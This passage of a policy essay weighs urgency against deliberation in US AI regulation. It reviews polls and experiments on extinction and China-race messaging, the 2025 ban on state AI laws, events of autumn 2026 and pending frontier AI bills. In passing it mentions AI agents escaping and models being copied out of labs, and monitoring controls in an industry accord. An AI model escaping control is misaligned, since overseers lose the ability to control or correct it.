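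Confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale among people who had known only a little about the subject, compared with 0.3 points for the audience as a whole. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, since an hour of argument does teach a newcomer something, but people can also feel surer because they have heard one side presented well. The survey could not distinguish between these explanations.

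### Whether extinction warnings move people to act

Campaigners need people to worry, and also to sign petitions and call their representatives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have failed to get people to act. They blame people's habit of avoiding thoughts of death, their poor intuition for exponential growth, and the lack of anything in ordinary life that resembles an AI takeover. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. They want to mobilize the public, so it isn't in their interest to find that warnings about the danger they consider worst don't work.

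An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked theme might still move many people, and the highest-ranked might move hardly any. The test also did not examine why extinction did badly, so the three psychological explanations remain guesses. Trippenbach and colleagues admit a related problem with the highest-ranked theme, which is that people in focus groups cared about their jobs but seldom connected the worry to politics.

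A British trial came closer to measuring action. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, describes how Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and present harms moved people more than future ones. If this is right, an appeal to a closing window is at an inherent disadvantage because it asks people to act today on a harm that hasn't arrived.

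The same essay contrasts about 300 people at PauseAI's biggest protest with more than 1,800 signatures against one Pennsylvania data center. The contrast proves little, because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest. The essay also reports that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing a Seismic Foundation survey. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the foundation's 2025 survey as evidence that such concern has held steady at around 60%. Until someone reconciles these figures, neither is a good basis for claiming a trend.

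Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people, and measured both their opinions and actions such as signing real petitions and giving money. They found that the chatbots influenced actions, but found no correlation between the chatbots' effects on opinions and their effects on actions. A warning's effect on survey answers may therefore not predict whether people will act on it, for example by writing to their senators.

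### What race messages do

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early experiment on race messages, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All 2,000 American participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, and each of the others also read a short news article. Everyone then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages.

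| Message in the article | Person quoted | Effect on support for military investment | Effect on support for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | Little or none | Little or none |
| An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | 27% lower | Little or none |
| An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and AI should serve everyone | Stephen Hawking | Little or none | Little or none |

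The call to stay ahead of China thus had almost no effect, while one warning about the race itself reduced support for racing. But the control group had also read that a race was beginning, so the experiment could measure only the effect of adding a second race message, not the effect of the first. Oddly, Musk's warning of war had an effect and Hawking's didn't. The messenger may have mattered, or the single effect among six comparisons may be partly due to chance.

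Many participants didn't treat military investment and cooperation as mutually exclusive, and 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. GovAI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.05 between the two answers, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one opposed the other. Among people who had read Musk's warning, the correlation was −0.12, so a few more seem to have noticed a trade-off. In every group, 12 to 14% answered "don't know" to each statement, which suggests that none of the messages made people more willing to take a position.

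Few controlled experiments have tested race messages since then. The closest newer evidence is an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, which asked people the same question twice. At first, 19% preferred policies that allow rapid AI development and 66% preferred limits. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33% preferred rapid development and 50% preferred limits.

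A shift of 14 to 16 points is large, but the poll had no control group, and asking people again right after mentioning a threat probably encourages them to change their answer. In its summary's section on how to use the data, the group writes that the threat "can soften support for restrictions". Even so, limits kept a 17-point lead under conditions that favoured the other side.

### How the question changes the answer

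Both camps can find a poll that seems to show the public on their side. RAND, an American research organisation, asked 2,000 people in spring 2025 how important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% gave at least a 6, and RAND took this as "a resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win. But the question didn't include any trade-offs, so the same person could sincerely rate leadership at 8 and safety at 9.

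In April 2026 the polling company Change Research did ask voters about the trade-off. It had 2,702 registered voters choose between stricter AI rules and the lead over China, and most chose the rules, even if that meant potentially giving up the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) also reports that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In the company's March 2025 survey, most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, but most also preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. RAND's result and Swartz's are therefore compatible, because most people want to lead but want rules more.

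But a forced choice also biases the answers. The voters had to imagine how strict the rules would be and how much of its lead the United States would lose. Someone who pictured a month's delay could readily choose the rules, but might answer differently if told that China would gain permanent dominance. The two polls also leave out the possibility of having audits and safety tests while keeping most of the lead.

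Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 adults asked in June, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. The 43% is much lower than RAND's 72% because it leaves out the "somewhat" group. Including that group gives 77%. Similarly, about 45% chose a 9 or 10 in RAND's survey, close to Pew's 43%. Public opinion may hardly have changed between the two surveys.

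Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in developing AI, 12% think the United States is, and 33% are unsure. Comparisons of chips and models show the United States ahead. Politicians who warn that the country is about to lose its lead are often talking to people who think it already has. Nobody seems to have tested whether that belief makes the warning more or less alarming.

Other polls found results similar to Swartz's. The essay on extinction messages cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll paid for by actors, musicians and writers who fear for their work. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed seven countries and found the strongest support for regulating AI in Britain and in China and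 the United States, the two countries supposedly racing each other.

| Poll | When | What it asked | Result | Who ran it or paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Spring 2025 | Importance of American leadership, with no trade-off | 72% above the midpoint | RAND, from its own income and philanthropic gifts |
| Jones | Published March 2026 | Support for guardrails, copyright and leading China | Guardrails and copyright more popular than leading China | Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations |
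| Swartz | April 2026 | Stricter rules or the lead over China | Majority for stricter rules | Change Research, which sells polling data; no outside sponsor named |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | Importance of American leadership, with no trade-off | 43% extremely or very important | Pew's own survey |
| America's New Majority Project | Undated | Rapid development or limits, before and after considering a Chinese lead | Rapid development rose from 19% to 33% | Published by the advocacy group itself |

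### A direct test of both kinds of urgency

Nearly all these studies measure people's opinions shortly after a message. They seldom measure whether people reason worse or stop listening to objections, so they provide little evidence on whether urgency cuts deliberation short. A reader whose estimate of the chance of extinction rises from 5% to 20% may have panicked or may have learned something. Field's small experiment, in which AI researchers read warnings before rating statements about AI, has the same limit. Most of the fear messages also lacked a deadline, and the studies of race messages didn't isolate the effect of one, so the messages' effects can't be attributed to urgency.

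An experiment could compare the two kinds of urgency directly by using a single proposal, such as a bill requiring outside tests before a company trains a much more capable model. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of four articles, equally long and vivid and quoting the same unnamed senator. A fifth group would read only a neutral summary of the bill.

| | No deadline | Closing window |
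|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing control | AI could escape human control, so Congress should pass the bill | The same, and the chance to act will be gone within a year |
| Race with China | The bill could cost the country its lead, so Congress should reject it | The same, and a lead lost this year will never come back |

The researchers would focus less on people's opinions of the bill than on what they did next. They could ask participants whether Congress should vote immediately or hold three months of hearings first. They could also offer ten short arguments, five on each side, and record how many opposing arguments each person opened and how long they spent on them. They would make some arguments on both sides deliberately bad to test whether people in a hurry still noticed. Finally, they would tell everyone that experts dispute the deadline and check who changed their mind, both right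 away and two weeks later.

In each row, the difference between the two columns is the effect of adding a deadline. Testing whether that effect is larger in one row than in the other takes a lot of people, because both differences are uncertain. If a deadline reduced listening by 0.2 standard deviations more on one side than on the other (a small gap by the usual conventions), researchers would need about 780 people for each of the four articles to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For a gap half that size, they would need about 3,100 for each article, or about 12,500 in all, which is not many more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

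## What urgency does to public decision-making

A legislature has rules about whom it must hear, and for how long, before it can act. If a warning persuades its leaders to suspend those rules, members have less time to deliberate, even if they are all still thinking clearly.

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde use the term "securitizing move" for declaring that an issue threatens the existence of something people value, such as a nation, and that normal procedures are too slow to save it. Someone who makes this move is trying to take the issue out of ordinary politics, where people handle most public issues by arguing, voting and dividing up money. The move succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim and puts up with measures it would otherwise reject, such as secrecy or rule by decree. Buzan and his colleagues mostly regard success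 as a failure of politics, and would rather bring issues back into ordinary debate.

Securitization theory describes the effect of calling something a threat, whether or not the threat is real. A true warning about a comet would go through the same steps as a false one about a foreign plot. The theory therefore can't settle whether AI deserves emergency treatment, but it suggests asking whose agreement the speaker needed and whether those people gave it.

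Elaine Scarry, a literature professor at Harvard, argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that emergencies still allow for thinking because people can do much of it beforehand. Someone giving CPR has only minutes, but follows steps that doctors worked out earlier and that the rescuer has practised. Switzerland built shelters for nearly its whole population so that protecting people in a nuclear war wouldn't depend on improvisation. The equivalent for AI would be to decide before a crisis who can order a laboratory to stop, on what evidence and for how long, and who can overrule the order. This works best for emergencies that resemble earlier ones, as cardiac arrests do, whereas an AI taking over a country would have no precedent.

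### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. The ban would have covered laws regulating AI models or automated decisions, except those that made AI easier to deploy or treated it like any other technology. The budget procedure they used requires only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. The House passed the bill by one vote after debating through the night. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known the ban was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

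Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back in a race with China. Trump's officials said much the same. Because budget bills are supposed to be about money, Cruz made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband funds.

The ban would have stopped every state legislature from passing new AI rules and state attorneys general from enforcing existing ones. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected. The ban would have left Congress as the only US legislature free to regulate frontier AI, but Congress offered no federal standard in exchange and had shown little sign of regulating.

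Senator Marsha Blackburn comes from Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz, then dropped that deal and helped lead the effort to remove the ban. Before dawn on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it. The count exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they had clearly lost. Still, the Senate, as the audience, rejected the securitizing move using an ordinary rule that lets any senator offer amendments to a budget bill.

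After Republican leaders failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, which didn't need the Senate's agreement. He again cited a race with the country's adversaries. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The order restricted states less than the ban would have, because a president can't repeal state laws and states could still pass new ones.

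According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The ban that the House passed would have prevented states from enforcing such laws until 2035.

There was no good reason to hurry the ban through, by the test for when waiting is worthwhile. Even if state laws were slowing American developers by 5%, a month of hearings on the ban would have shortened the United States' lead over China by about a day and a half. That 5% seems high for 2025, when few such laws were in force. Hearings could easily have been worth the lost time, if only because members of the House would have learned what they were voting on.

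Supporters of a single national standard have since offered more in return for it, proposing some federal rules to replace the state ones. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

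### September 2026

After current and former Anthropic researchers warned that AI could kill everyone, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, drafted a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to bring the House back "immediately" and keep it in session until Congress advanced bipartisan safeguards. The House was due to meet for only one more week, then recess until 9 November, after the midterm elections. Solender reports that members of both parties had proposed something similar that week (2026, *Scoop*). On 13 September, Senator Adam Schiff wrote that "we can't wait" (2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

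This was almost a textbook securitizing move, since it was about the survival of the species. But Liccardo asked for more of the ordinary process. He wanted members in the Capitol, and wrote that the pending bills deserved "consideration, public debate, thoughtful amendment, and action". The House Democrats did, however, treat the question of whether to act as closed. In another passage, quoted in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), they wrote that reasonable people could disagree about how Congress should regulate AI, but "we cannot disagree about the imperative for Congress to act".

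Johnson refused to recall the House, telling NBC that he would do so "if we had a solution". He said the companies couldn't agree on guardrails and knew more about the technology than Congress did. Phifer also reports that Johnson thought AI companies could stop work whenever they liked. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, wanted "decisive action now so that we can slow down".

Members had already done a good deal of work. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor. The Speaker largely controls what reaches the floor, so Johnson was partly responsible for the lack of a solution. But he also had a point, because no bill seemed to have enough support to pass and neither party had united around a plan, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront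 a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Leaders who ask people to rely on one person's judgment usually cite an emergency, but Trump denied that there was one.

On 29 September, Trump, Johnson and several members of the Cabinet had lunch at the White House with the heads of the big AI companies. Six companies signed the White House accord that day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it recommends for companies with frontier models:

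- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", created no legal duties but left open the possibility of writing its terms into law. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology executives to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

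Earlier that day, Senator Mark Warner had asked the Senate to pass a safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill immediately unless a senator objects. The bill, which didn't have a number yet, would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to impose technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it, and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

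Cruz objected that the bill gave the board too much power. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and said Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". He also brought up the patchwork of state laws and the race with China, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

By now the two sides had swapped positions on whether Congress should hurry. In 2025 Cruz had wanted to use a budget bill to close the states' AI debate for ten years, but in 2026 he defended careful procedure against a senator who wanted to skip it. Johnson, who had already objected to a rushed moratorium, promised on 29 September that Congress would "further deliberate in the days ahead", though the House calendar had no sessions until November. Both men also warned that China would get ahead. For them, the race was a reason for Congress to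 take its time, because AI companies could keep building in the meantime.

Cruz's objection could still be right. Hearings are meant for questions like who should be able to overrule a safety board, and for anyone with a long timeline, the expected loss from another month would have been small. Passing the bill in September also wouldn't have protected anyone in October, because somebody first had to appoint the board and write its standards. But under the test, waiting counts only if people use it to learn something. A seven-week recess in which nobody holds a hearing has the same *p* × *L* as seven weeks of hearings, but almost none of the *G*.

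The accord was the quickest decision of the month. No committee had examined it, and nobody outside the talks could propose an amendment. But it was easy to reverse, which makes the haste more forgivable.

### Comparing the steps

The table compares two steps justified mainly by the race with China and two justified mainly by the danger from AI itself. The ban on state laws is the version the House passed, and the last column covers the domestic pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

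| | Ban on state AI laws | White House accord | Warner's bill | Sanders and Casar's pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo it? | Yes, by a new law, which would normally need more votes than the ban did | Yes, any company can walk away | Yes, by a new law | Yes, by a new law, but lost time stays lost |
| Whom does it shut out? | State legislatures and attorneys general | Everyone outside the talks | Committees and witnesses, by the procedure Warner chose | No legislature, though companies must stop some work |
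| When does it end? | After ten years, whatever China does | No date or condition | No date or condition | When a new department has staff and rules |
| Can outsiders check the claim behind it? | Partly, from data centers and published models | The same | Partly, from incidents that companies disclose | The same |
| What if the claim is wrong? | A decade without state rules, for nothing | Dangers go unregulated for longer | Needless paperwork and some late releases | Delayed benefits and a smaller lead |

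Adding up the columns would be a mistake, because the totals depend heavily on which steps were included. Urgency about the AI race also produced export controls on chips, which didn't shut out any legislature. Fear of losing control of AI led Yudkowsky to propose enforcing a worldwide halt even at some risk of nuclear war, and few things would be harder to undo than that.

As the first row shows, the ban on state laws could pass the Senate with a simple majority, but a bill to lift it would normally need 60 votes. A pause would need 60 votes to pass and 60 to repeal, so senators would at least have to find broad support before making a decision that is hard to reverse.

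Outsiders have trouble checking either the danger claim or the race claim, because laboratories don't release some of their models and the public knows about escaped agents mostly from the companies' own reports. Making such reports compulsory would help people judge the danger claim, whether or not the evidence supported it. A rule that would help them judge the race claim is harder to devise, since American lawmakers can't order a Chinese company to disclose anything.

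### Whether a pause protects deliberation

Pause advocates can say that their urgency is different because a pause would stop AI development while the legislature kept working. Legislators could then hold hearings without worrying that a new model would make their evidence out of date.

There is a good precedent for pausing research to deliberate and then resuming it. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. During the three-year pause, its advisers held public meetings and commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits. The government resumed funding in December 2017 under new rules for reviewing such work.

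In the test, a pause lowers *p*, the chance that the window closes in any given month, which makes more waiting worthwhile. In the earlier example, where each month of deliberation is worth half as much as the one before, the third month breaks even if *p* is 2%. If a pause cut *p* to 0.5%, the fifth month would break even, allowing two more months of useful deliberation. Real committees may need much longer to learn enough, but if their learning slows at all, the wish to deliberate can justify only a fairly short pause. The case for a halt of many years has to rest on the time that safety research needs.

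Opponents have three replies, and the first is about enforcement. The virus pause was easy to enforce because the government funded the experiments. AI companies have their own money and strong reasons to carry on, so enforcing an AI pause would require someone to inspect data centers and punish cheating. Even milder bills would create such powers. A bipartisan proposal from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a kill switch in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them shut down.

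It matters which part of the government gets such powers. Representative Lori Trahan said her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of burying it in the national security apparatus. Securitization theorists likewise want grave dangers dealt with through ordinary politics. Racing could also require emergency powers, such as the government control of AGI development that Aschenbrenner expected.

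Opponents also worry that a temporary halt will become permanent. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. In 2025 the country still had no permanent site for spent fuel, and the halt was still in place. Emergency powers can also last for decades. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than 45 years. A halt that ends when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe could easily last as long as California's.

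The last reply is that Congress might waste the time a pause would give it. It has passed no law on frontier AI in the more than three years since the pause letter. A pause might even delay Congress further, because committees often finish work only when something forces them to.

A sunset clause would partly address the last two worries. If a pause ended after a year unless Congress voted to extend it, members would have to re-examine the evidence and say in public what they had done with the time. The clause would not help with enforcement, and developers might wait out the year while stockpiling chips.

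### Whether a lost lead is permanent too

People who want to race can object that a pause could have permanent effects even if the law itself is reversible. Congress could quickly repeal a mistaken pause, but China might have taken the lead by then, and that lead might be permanent if AI soon starts improving itself.

The objection is sound. Repealing a law may not undo its effects, which is why a long halt by the United States alone is so hard to defend. But pause advocates can make the same argument about letting AI companies carry on. A company that withdraws a model still can't take back a copy that has escaped or that a foreign government has stolen. Since both sides can point to an irreversible loss, the comparison depends on how likely each loss is and how much a particular step would change that likelihood.

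A possible permanent loss also justifies hurrying only the decisions that affect it. As with delayed cures, hearings on a safety bill don't add to the loss, because laboratories keep training models during the hearings. A state law on chatbots for children is very unlikely to decide the balance of power.

### How soon the new bills would take effect

By December 2026, members of Congress had put three serious bills on frontier AI on the table. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

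- Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer's SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others.
- Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

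None of these bills would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were still planning to override them in their own draft in September, and an earlier version of Trahan's bill would have done so for three years. Congress passed nothing that autumn, but by the end of it members had better bills to choose from. That doesn't prove the wait was wise, because a risky choice can still turn out well.

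The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act showed one way to legislate quickly and openly. They published an outline on 19 November and asked for criticism, then released draft text on 2 December, which Targeted News Service carried. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Beyer said it was vital that Congress act "swiftly, and that we get it right". Because Maloy is a Republican, the bill is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties.

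The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. The bill would also allow a federal centre for AI standards to limit how fast a company's models improve and to require human oversight of AI research. If these powers are among the delayed measures, they would start four months after March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

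Whether 18 months is too long depends on the monthly chance that the window closes. The table uses three monthly rates: the one implied by the expert panel's dates for AGI, the 2% from the earlier examples, and the one for someone who gives even odds of superintelligence within a year. The first and third are rates for the arrival of a technology, so they only roughly approximate the chance that the window closes.

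| Time before rules start | 0.13% a month | 2% a month | 5.6% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.4% | 6% | 16% |
| 12 months | 2% | 22% | 50% |
| 18 months | 2% | 30% | 65% |

If the first column is right, 18 months is a reasonable time to hire experts and write careful rules, but if the last is right, the rules will probably come too late. At 2% a month, skipping a month of hearings would lower the chance of being too late by about 1.4 percentage points, while cutting the lead time from 18 months to 12 would lower it by 9. An advocate in a hurry should therefore put less effort into getting Congress to skip hearings and more into getting the regulator ready sooner, for example by funding it before the bill passes. A shorter lead time would also cut some deliberation, since agencies usually spend part of it publishing draft rules and taking comments on them.

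The emergency orders come close to what Scarry recommends. Congress would decide in advance who can stop a model, and the sponsors say they want the power to be targeted, with due process for the companies. An order improvised during a crisis would probably have neither. In September, Senator Brian Schatz, a cosponsor of Warner's bill, suggested a cruder plan in which the Senate would return to deal with an AI catastrophe if one happened before the election, and could otherwise wait until afterwards. His plan would work for a danger that starts with a survivable disaster.

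The White House has moved faster than Congress. By early December, its SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, about three months after the accord, even though the administration had argued against government intervention. It could set the deadline quickly because it didn't need hearings or a vote, and the next president could drop the requirement just as quickly.

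Some safety advocates also see public attention as a closing window. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. He feared that passing it would close a wide-open policy window, because Congress would consider the matter dealt with. If he is right, someone who believes time is short has a reason to reject the first bill that could pass.
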